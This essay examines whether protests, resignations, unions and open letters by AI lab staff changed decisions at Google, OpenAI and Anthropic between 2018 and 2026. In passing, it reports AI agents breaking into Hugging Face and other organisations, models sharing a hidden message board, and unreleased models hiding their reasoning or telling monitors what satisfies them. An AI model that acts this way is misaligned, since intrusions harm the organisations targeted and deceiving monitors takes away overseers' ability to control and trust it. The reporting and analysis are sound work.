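Labs' spending on researchers supports the first part of this argument. In 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license technology from the start-up Character.AI, according to Fortune (2026). The deal also brought back Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He left again in June 2026, for OpenAI. Two days after he announced the move, the Nobel Prize winner John Jumper said he was going to Anthropic (Axios, *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*, 2026).

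The commentary also concedes that perhaps no employee can stop a release alone, that executives control the enormous training budgets, and that others, often with similar ideas, replace those who resign in frustration. Another limit is that labs compete hardest for people who make models more capable, and most of those who sign petitions or study safety are not among the 100. A researcher who leaves for a better offer is also using their scarcity to raise their pay, which does not change the old employer's policy.

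### Google and military work, 2018 to 2026

In September 2017 Google signed an 18-month contract to supply AI for Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme for analysing drone footage. After journalists revealed the contract in March 2018, more than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel it and stay out of the business of war. At least a dozen resigned, according to Fortune (2018). On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud division, told staff that Google would not sign a follow-on contract.

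The staff probably changed this decision. Greene had been pushing to win government customers, so Google had originally planned to pursue this kind of work. But Google gave up fairly little. It kept working on Maven until the contract ran out in March 2019, and people who knew of the decision told The Intercept (2018) that the company had not ruled out other military AI contracts. The organisers understood Greene differently, and told the signers in an email quoted in Bloomberg's *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018) that Google "will not pursue similar DoD contracts".

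Google then published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that violated international norms, and later that year it dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract. The protest changed what Google sold, but the Pentagon still got Maven. Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* recounts that Palantir and other contractors took over the work.

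Google removed the pledge on 4 February 2025, after six years and eight months. Demis Hassabis co-wrote a blog post explaining the decision on the grounds that democracies should lead in AI (Fortune, 2025). By then Google had become less tolerant of protest. In 2024 it fired more than two dozen employees who had demonstrated against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with Israel.

Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Employees of Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking the leaders of both companies to "continue to refuse" such uses, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. Nearly a thousand people signed. In a passage quoted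 in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, the signers argued that the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in, a strategy that works only "if none of us know where the others stand".

An executive who learns what a rival's engineers want still doesn't know what the rival's chief executive will do, and a company gains most by accepting a deal when the others refuse. *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns and kept control of its technical safeguards. Pressure from staff may have helped to secure those terms, but nobody has shown that it did.

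Google signed an AI deal with the Pentagon on 27 April. The same day, more than 600 of its employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject all classified work, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. More than 20 of them were directors or vice presidents. The contract discourages mass surveillance and autonomous weapons but gives Google no veto over lawful uses, and Google agreed to adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Senior managers had repeatedly told staff that the company wouldn't give in, a DeepMind researcher told Transformer, and employees learned of the deal from the news.

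The same method had worked eight years earlier, and it may have failed this time for several reasons. Far fewer people signed, although the company had roughly doubled in size. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms. The government had just punished Anthropic by naming it a supply-chain risk and ordering the military to stop using its products, so Google risked losing far more than one contract if it refused. The 2018 protest did have a late effect. The New York Times reported in March that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on a company that had withdrawn once before.

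### One researcher with a great deal of leverage

Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, tried a different approach that relied directly on the scarcity of talent. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner recounts planning to persuade Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini models, to threaten to leave. Dean had signed a pledge against autonomous weapons in 2018 and a legal brief supporting Anthropic in 2026.

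The threat could have been strong financially. Reuters valued such Pentagon deals at up to $200 million each, according to International Business Times' *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). Google had paid $2.7 billion in the deal that brought back Shazeer. If losing Dean would have cost a similar amount, refusing the contract would have made financial sense as long as it lowered the chance of losing him by more than about seven percentage points (200/2,700). This comparison leaves out whatever else the government might have done to Google, which may have worried Pichai more than losing the contract.

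Turner believes that Dean could have stopped the deal, and infers from the contract's lack of binding limits that Dean never threatened to leave. That follows only if a threat would have worked, which is the point in question. If Dean had made a threat and Pichai had ignored it, the contract would look the same. So we can't tell from this episode whether one hard-to-replace researcher could have changed Google's decision. Turner left in June. Dean left in August and did not publicly connect his departure with the Pentagon.

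### The DeepMind union

Some of DeepMind's London staff are trying to organise so that they don't have to rely on one famous colleague. In May 2026, 98 per cent of the Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind who voted backed a bid for recognition, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. They want Google to end Israeli and US military use of its AI, restore the old pledge, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. Some staff have discussed "research strikes", in which they would avoid work that significantly improves products such as Gemini.

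Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily. On 12 November two unions asked the UK's Central Arbitration Committee to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a WIRED report. The ballot would cover 1,000 to 1,200 people, and Google would have to respect the result.

Even if the union wins, it may not get a say over contracts. UK law limits a union's influence to matters such as working conditions (Semafor, *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize*, 2026), and DeepMind argues that staff can bargain only over things like hours and holiday pay. A right to refuse particular projects might count as a working condition, but a ban on selling to the Pentagon would be much harder to classify as one.

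Google's Pentagon contract hasn't changed, but staff may already have won a smaller concession. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, interviewed Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who quit in October over Google's military work. Liguori also published DeepMind's employment contract, which forbids staff to disparage the company for the rest of their lives. Steinhorn (2026), citing Liguori and two union supporters, reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that DeepMind is now considering amending that clause.

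The organisers told Steinhorn they want a union before the company can say automation has made them replaceable. The Brookings commentary predicted that AI researchers' power would grow along with the technology. But if labs keep automating their own research, as Anthropic has with Fable and Mythos, a strike would do them less harm, and researchers' scarcity will give them less leverage just as the decisions become more serious.

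### Three disputes at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff won the clearest victory in November 2023, after the board dismissed Sam Altman. Directors reportedly believed that he had misled them, for example by falsely leading one director to think that another wanted a third removed. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, 95 per cent of employees signed a letter demanding that the board reinstate him and resign. They threatened to leave together, and Microsoft had offered to hire them.

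Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. He regained his board seat in March 2024 and still runs the company three years after the revolt. Investors also wanted him back, so the employees were only partly responsible for his return. But the directors, who had the formal authority to dismiss him, could not make the dismissal last because a company with only 5 per cent of its staff would have been worth very little.

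Several of the people most worried about long-run risk, including Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo, apparently didn't sign, although Leike did call on the board to resign. The 95 per cent who signed may still have cared about safety. The board had explained very little, and a signer could reasonably have thought that the company's collapse wouldn't make anyone safer.

Leike led OpenAI's superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company. The team looked for ways to control AI much more intelligent than people, and OpenAI had promised it 20 per cent of the company's computing power. Both resigned in May 2024. Leike complained that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had come second to products. Altman agreed that there was much more to do, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote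 that the company was willing to delay releases for safety. OpenAI dissolved the team and spread its work across other research groups.

Eight people known for their concern about safety left OpenAI within a few months, at least two of them reportedly dismissed for leaking. Sutskever and Leike had scarce skills, but these gave them little power over the budget they wanted a share of, which executives controlled. A few departures did not stop OpenAI from building products, and once the two had left, they had no more work to withhold.

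Employees who left earlier had a more lasting effect by starting a rival company. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the beginning of 2021 and founded Anthropic, which five years later refused the Pentagon terms that OpenAI accepted. Only people who can raise the money can do this, and Anthropic now competes in the race that some of its own staff fear.

In October 2026 the conflict over safety at OpenAI ended with the company dismissing three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research into the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI said that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*,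 it added that they had broken the policies more than once, and not only in their dealings with an outside evaluator.

The researchers call this a pretext. Balesni says that in the exit call OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Korbak says he was told only that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and got nothing in writing. He said in a post quoted by the Associated Press (2026) that talking to METR was his job. Wang says she was told the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says she had once needed that inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove her access.

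Wang's account fits OpenAI's statement that the matter went beyond METR, but OpenAI has not published evidence or said what any of the three did. Employers often have legal reasons to keep such details private. Both accounts may be partly true, since a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against employees it finds inconvenient. The uncertainty may itself deter colleagues who remain, because they can't tell which conversations are safe.

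In a parting letter, the three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators, preserve the ability to monitor its models and let its researchers talk openly with outsiders. OpenAI said it strongly agreed, and in November it signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators. Altman had already announced wider access for evaluators on 12 September, before the dismissals, so the agreements can't be attributed to the letter. The three also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups, according to the newsletter thezvi. Granting that request would be better evidence of OpenAI's intentions than endorsing the general aims, which almost any company would do.

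| Case | Demand | Numbers | Outcome | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Cancel the contract and avoid military work | Over 4,000 signers, at least 12 resignations | Google did not renew, and published a pledge | Pledge removed after six years and eight months |
| OpenAI revolt, 2023 | Reinstate Altman and replace the board | 95% of staff | Altman returned within days | He is still chief executive |
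| Superalignment team, 2024 | More priority and computing power for safety | Both leaders, among eight safety-minded leavers | OpenAI dissolved the team | Nothing won |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", 2026 | Refuse two military uses of AI | Nearly 1,000 signers at two companies | OpenAI signed within hours of Anthropic's refusal, Google two months later | Nothing won |
| OpenAI dismissals, 2026 | Keep evaluators, monitoring and open discussion | Three researchers | OpenAI agreed in principle, but the three lost their jobs | Evaluators signed in November, as already promised |

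Many employees backed both of the successful efforts, but that can't fully explain why they succeeded, because nearly a thousand people signed the 2026 letter and won nothing. In 2018 Google could satisfy its staff by letting one contract expire. In 2023 OpenAI's employees could leave for jobs elsewhere, and they wanted what the company's investors wanted. No group in these cases forced a lab to give up, for the sake of safety, something it considered commercially important.

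### Safety or the value of the company

The Brookings commentary treats employees as caring less about the share price than their leaders do. That is probably true on average, since leaders own more shares, but many employees own enough to care. By September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to list at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI hoped for more than $1 trillion, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026). Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026) reports that, according to DeepMind staff, colleagues were rushing to join such labs before they listed, hoping the shares would make them rich.

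An employee with $5 million in shares who supports a safety delay stands to lose $500,000 if the delay lowers the shares' value by 10 per cent. OpenAI's employees had a similar financial stake in November 2023, when they were expecting to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion and the sale depended on the company surviving. They may also have acted out of loyalty to Altman, fear for their jobs, or belief in the mission. Everyone who signed the letter signed the same text, so we can't tell from it which motive mattered most.

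Equity may also help explain what staff protest. A $200 million Pentagon contract is tiny compared with the value of a frontier lab, so employees can oppose it with little risk to the value of their shares. Slowing the next model could reduce that value much more. More than a thousand lab employees did support a slowdown in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, but they asked for government help with an international effort, which need not put their own company behind its competitors.

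Some people act against their financial interest. Kokotajlo gave up equity when he left OpenAI in 2024 so that he could criticise the company. Wealth can also make people more independent, because someone who has already sold several million dollars' worth of shares can afford to resign. A stock market listing may therefore make long-serving staff less dependent on their equity, while new recruits, who have yet to earn their shares, would still depend on the share price.

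### Whether concern rises with seniority

Staff would hardly need to force a lab's leaders to be careful if those leaders worried more than everyone else. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He was speaking for himself, in reply to a colleague's public resignation.

Two months later, an Axios report gave a different account, based on more than two dozen sources familiar with discussions inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Multiple employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety and felt that the executives had become "out of touch with the severity of safety risks", in the words of Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. The employees were worried about unreleased models that hide their reasoning or give explanations meant to satisfy human monitors. Some thought the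 problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop, according to Daily Sabah.

OpenAI answered that new safety requirements could slow its releases. International Business Times' *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us". Anthropic's shares fell below their listing price for the first time that morning. The report may not have caused the fall, but employees who own shares will have noticed the timing.

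Neither claim about seniority is based on a count. Marks was describing people he knows or has heard of, and he is senior himself. The Axios sources chose or agreed to speak to a journalist, which people who are satisfied with their executives have less reason to do.

The claims may also be about different people. A senior employee in Marks's sense could be a research lead with ten years' experience and no say over releases, while the Axios sources were complaining about executives. Concern could increase with seniority among researchers and then fall among those who answer to investors.

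A second possibility is that executives are worried and build the models anyway. Marks himself says companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Dario Amodei has warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet in less than a year, and Anthropic's share prospectus listed existential risk to humanity among its risk factors, so the company's leaders must know about the danger. An engineer who watches them keep to the release schedule may still conclude that they don't understand the danger.

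These explanations call for different tactics. If executives don't know what their engineers have seen, an engineer with a clear demonstration might persuade them. If they know but feel trapped by competition, another internal warning won't change their course, though they might welcome rules that also bind their rivals. An anonymous survey of staff at each lab about specific models, with answers broken down by rank, would help show which explanation applies there.

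## What public warnings and outside writing have changed

Lab employees who can't persuade their executives in private can go public. Writers outside the labs have seldom had any other option. Some have influenced AI a great deal, though not always in the direction they wanted.

### Eliezer Yudkowsky and the founding of the labs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, has never worked at a frontier lab. In 2000 he co-founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which at first aimed to build an AI smarter than people. He soon came to think such an AI would probably destroy humanity unless its makers first solved what researchers now call alignment. He explained why in hundreds of blog posts, many of them on LessWrong, a website he started in 2009. A good number of today's safety researchers came to the field through these posts.

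Yudkowsky also played a part in the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI. Cade Metz reported in The New York Times in 2021 that Yudkowsky introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg to the investor Peter Thiel in 2010, and that Thiel's firm then invested in their new company, DeepMind. Sam Altman wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded, had interested many people in AGI and "was critical in the decision to start openai".

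Altman may have been needling a critic, because he also credited Yudkowsky with doing more than anyone to speed up AGI, which Yudkowsky had spent years warning against. Still, founders don't usually exaggerate how much they owe to others. The introduction to Thiel is a more definite event, but it may have made less difference. Hassabis and Legg were looking for rich backers, and Thiel was already giving money to Yudkowsky's institute, so they might have reached him another way.

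Yudkowsky's larger effect was probably to convince ambitious people that AGI was possible and would matter enormously. Some then studied the danger, and others decided to build AGI before someone less careful did. In a March 2023 Time article, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. By then the companies he had helped to inspire were competing with each other, and no government took up the idea.

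### "AI 2027" and the White House

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published "AI 2027", a detailed story of how AI might overtake people within a few years. Arizona State University's *Responsible innovation and AI acceleration* (2025) summarises the plot, in which AI systems become better at improving themselves, countries and companies race to stay ahead, and institutions can't keep up. In one of the story's two endings, the leading American lab slows down in time, and in the other, AI kills nearly everyone.

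The following month Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, that he had read "AI 2027". Few outside writers reach someone that senior. But when Douthat asked whether the US government could pause AI if it had to, Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on. Much of the plot is about a race with China, so a reader can easily finish "AI 2027" more determined to win. The administration published its AI plan that July under the title "Winning the Race".

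David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, was even less receptive. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) describes him as thinking that the predictions of catastrophe had been wrong and that AI was improving gradually. There is no public sign that "AI 2027" changed a government decision. The group has since moved from prediction to advice. In July 2026 it proposed slowing research so that superintelligence would not arrive until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). No government has adopted that plan.

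### Four public warnings

| Warning | Demand | Signers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Over 30,000, mostly from outside the leading labs | No lab paused |
| "A Right to Warn", June 2024 | Let staff criticise their labs and report risks without punishment | 13 current and former lab employees | Some legal protection later, but no lab publicly adopted the whole list |
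| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | US support for an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown | 1,224 lab employees by the next day, including executives | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |
| Jacob Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | No specific request | One researcher | Over 100 million views and promises of legislation |

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organised the 2023 letter. Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it, but Altman and Dario Amodei did not, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, earlier in the month the letter came out. Other AI researchers opposed the letter, including Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who thought it focused on hypothetical threats and ignored the misuse of existing AI. Yudkowsky refused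 to sign because he thought it asked for too little.

Three weeks later Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. That resembles a pause, but he presented it as the company's existing plan, not a response to the letter.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still thinks a pause "made little sense back then", because the models of 2023 were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This view is convenient for somebody who didn't sign, but the objection is serious if research on models is the only use of extra time. Governments could also have used six months to hire testers and write rules, and they were still doing both in 2026.

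"A Right to Warn" made narrower demands. Of its 13 signers, 11 had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and six withheld their names. The letter asked labs to stop using contracts to silence critics, to let staff report risks anonymously to the board, regulators and an outside body, and not to punish people who went public after those routes had failed. OpenAI had begun releasing former employees from contracts that barred criticism the month before, after a report in Vox, so the letter didn't prompt that change. California gave some lab employees legal protection in 2025. But DeepMind's employment contract still banned disparagement for life in October 2026. That same month, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute partly about talking to outsiders.

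### Who signed "Pacing the Frontier"

SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signers when the letter came out on 28 July. The signers pointed out that labs were close to automating AI research and that competition was too strong for any company to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

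Many of the signers have considerable authority, including Amodei and several of his co-founders at Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and OpenAI's chief research officer. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. So the statement was partly a warning from people who couldn't make the decisions and partly a request from the people in charge for rules that would also bind their rivals.

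Andrew Trask used headcounts from LinkedIn to estimate what share of each company's staff had signed by the evening of 28 July. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reprints his figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

| Company | Signers | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind and other Google signers | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
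| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

The headcounts presumably include salespeople, lawyers and others who don't build models, so the share among researchers must be higher. Mowshowitz thinks that far more than 4 per cent of the best-known people signed. Anthropic's share was three times OpenAI's. Anthropic's staff may worry more, but signing a letter is also easier when the chief executive has signed it. The other 96 per cent did not necessarily disagree, since some may never have seen the letter or may avoid petitions.

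Nate Soares, who runs MIRI, complained that the letter played down the danger. The letter opens by saying that AI could help create a much better future but that this "is not guaranteed". Soares compared this to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge will collapse and begin their joint statement by praising the commute. Mowshowitz agrees that the letter is vague but thinks this was the right choice, because a blunter text would have lost signers. The four warnings partly fit his view. The 2023 letter made the most drastic demand and had no lab leader's support. Several lab leaders signed the 2026 letter, but they could do so without changing anything their companies were doing.

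### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon was 27 and had spent three years, mostly at OpenAI, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He joined Anthropic that July. On 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and that both companies were "gambling with our lives". By the next morning his posts had reached more than 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

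Coxon argued that the labs' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He said that researchers carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies shouldn't make such a decision alone. Evan Hubinger, who still led a team at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Hubinger's reply probably did as much for Coxon's credibility as anything in Coxon's own posts, because a resignation is easy to dismiss as one person's disappointment.

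### From the Hugging Face attack to Anthropic's delay

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 28 July | Lab employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
| 29 July | Altman says he has discussed the need to slow AI with White House officials |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that Claude broke into three organisations |
| 5 August | Meta discloses a similar break-in |
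| 18 August | OpenAI explains why it has slowed its training |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 9 September | Members of Congress respond to Coxon |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier* |
| 29 September | President Trump and six AI companies sign a voluntary accord |
| 26 October | Anthropic's share prospectus mentions a delay in training |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares start trading |
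| 30 November | Amodei's second essay gives the length of the delay |

In his September essay, Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, though not to stop training. Anthropic would immediately let outside evaluators work inside the company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common limits, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported him.

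Members of Congress had responded to Coxon three days before the essay. IBTimes Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* quotes Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who had read all of Coxon's posts, calling them "highly concerning". Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Ted Lieu, a Democrat in the House, called the resignation "exhibit number 739" in favour of a bill he already backed.

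Lieu's joke fairly describes Coxon's effect on Congress. Cruz and Sanders had each been working on AI legislation before Coxon resigned. He gave them a new argument and a large audience, but no one has shown that he changed a vote, and Congress had passed none of the bills by early December.

### What the attack would have caused by itself

OpenAI would probably have slowed down even without any letter. Altman said the attack forced the company to pause training, which fits the reasons OpenAI gave in August. The attack also seems to have made other labs check their records. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* describes how Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs before announcing that Claude had broken into three organisations.

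Amodei's essay is harder to explain. He wrote that the attack and the speed at which AI was helping to build better AI had convinced him, but he already held a similar view before the attack. On 4 June, nearly seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic had called for a way to pause AI worldwide, because Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code and might soon be able to build its own successors. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published the same month, Amodei described political institutions as very slow.

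Neither of his two reasons was a warning from staff. But he took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the July letter, and he published four days after Coxon's posts, when Anthropic badly needed something to say. The letter probably affected how he worded his proposal, and Coxon's posts may have affected when he published it. Altman wrote that OpenAI had been discussing the same idea for weeks, so someone would probably have called for a slowdown that autumn even if Coxon had stayed in his job.

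Warnings seem to achieve much less when they don't follow an attack. Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that the "world is in peril". No lab announced that it would slow training in response. He was more senior than Coxon and his message was at least as grave, but AI agents had not yet broken into other companies. The comparison is imperfect because models also improved a great deal between February and September.

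Technical experts deserve some of the credit, along with the attack itself. Technical staff at Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, and outside investigators helped establish what the agents had done. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes how alarm grew in August as people learned that OpenAI's models had in effect shared a message board for months. Without the experts' work, OpenAI could have blamed the attack on a faulty test environment, and many people would have believed it.

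The warnings had less influence on the government's response. The White House met the leading labs a week after the July letter, but they discussed a voluntary framework that Trump had ordered in June, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. The accord of 29 September covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The July letter had called for a slowdown, and the president responded with an agreement to continue more carefully. The letter had also asked for an international effort. The closest result is a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced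 during a Chinese state visit in September.

### How much time Anthropic's delay buys

Amodei (2026) again rejected a pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November, but said that the labs had to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". He announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur adds in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

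Anthropic had made that decision by 26 October at the latest. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, cites the risk factors in the company's prospectus, which describe a delay of "more than a month" to protect the model from theft. That reason makes it less likely that the delay was a response to Coxon or the July letter, since both were mainly about losing control of AI rather than theft. But Amodei also gave alignment as a reason in November.

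Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the six-week delay will make dangerous capabilities arrive two to three days later (median), but thinks this is slightly too low. That is only about 6 per cent of the delay, because Anthropic's researchers will keep working with their existing models in the meantime.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop the next ones, and Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days. Waits like these delay progress more because they recur with every model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The longer delay is about a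 third of a year, compared with the "extra year or two" Amodei had hoped for in his September essay.

Both estimates come from the same model, so they don't confirm each other, and nobody can yet test a model of how superintelligence arrives. The model's makers also want a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. But their explanation doesn't depend on the exact numbers. A lab that postpones one training run and continues its other research should expect to lose much less time than the postponement lasts.

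If the estimate is roughly right, and if the warnings caused the whole delay, then they have postponed dangerous AI by about half a week. That figure leaves out anything the extra safety staff achieve. It also leaves out the benefit of practice, since Lifland thinks it useful for a lab to try out a waiting period before it needs a long one. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) is more critical in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had compared the September plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. After the second essay, he changed the lower speed from 50 to 85.

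### Warnings as marketing

Some critics think AI companies warn that their products are dangerous in order to make them sound powerful. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, writes that Anthropic already has a marketing department called "existential risk". Other critics suspect regulatory capture, in which a company helps write rules that serve its own interests, for instance by burdening smaller rivals. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

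Karpf (2026) argues more carefully in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He allows that Amodei's fears may be genuine, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and about to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed a slowdown. If every lab slows down equally, the leader stays ahead. Amodei's essay does little to remove the suspicion of self-interest, because it presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

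Albergotti has spent years judging what companies say about themselves, and he thinks Clark and Amodei are sincere. What people give up is better evidence of sincerity than one reporter's impression. Coxon left about ten weeks before Anthropic's shares started trading and presumably lost some shares by leaving, though he may have kept others from OpenAI. He denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt", and it is hard to see what he would have been promoting.

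Some of Amodei's proposals also don't fit the charge of capture well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as wanting states to be free in most areas to pass stricter laws than the federal one, and as saying that a lab should be liable for harm it carelessly causes even if it obeys the rules. A company trying to protect itself would ask for the opposite. But testing and audits cost a small lab a larger share of its income than they cost Anthropic, so the rules could favour Anthropic even if nobody designed them to.

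Some critics accept that the fear is sincere but still object. In a debate that Albergotti cites, Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, agreed that Anthropic's employees are worried, but argued that a worried company that builds AI regardless makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build it.

Arguments about motive can't settle whether a warning is true. Hugging Face detected the July attack itself and reported it to law enforcement before it knew that OpenAI was responsible, so the evidence for that danger doesn't depend on any lab's word. The evidence for Anthropic's delay does depend on the company's word, because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. Its author still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The share price rose about 7 per cent on the day of the announcement,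 but this doesn't help settle the matter, because index funds had to buy the shares that day anyway. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could check the company's internal plans and report whether it had meant to start in November.

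## Whether experts would decide better, and what right they would have to decide

People who warn about AI in public usually ask someone else to decide differently, but they could also ask to make the decisions themselves. There are too few AI labs to test whether technical experts run them better, but researchers have compared expert leaders with other leaders in hospitals, universities and motor racing. Specialists have also competed with skilled forecasters to predict AI's progress. Even if experts would decide better, that alone wouldn't give them the right to decide.

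### Goodall's theory of expert leadership

Amanda Goodall, a professor at Bayes Business School in London, argues that organisations perform best under people who have excelled at the organisation's core work. In her theory, an expert leader combines high ability in that work, long experience in the industry, and skill at managing people. She accepts that an expert who can't manage will fail, but thinks boards should first look for candidates who know the core work and only then compare their management styles.

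She suggests five ways such leaders might help. They choose strategies that fit the core work. For example, one study she cites found that chief executives with advanced science degrees spent more on research, while advanced degrees in business or law made no difference. Such leaders also set a high standard because they have met it themselves, and they recognise talent when they hire. Staff find them credible. They understand the conditions skilled people need, so they allow more freedom. Finally, because curiosity drew them to the work more than money did, they may plan further ahead.

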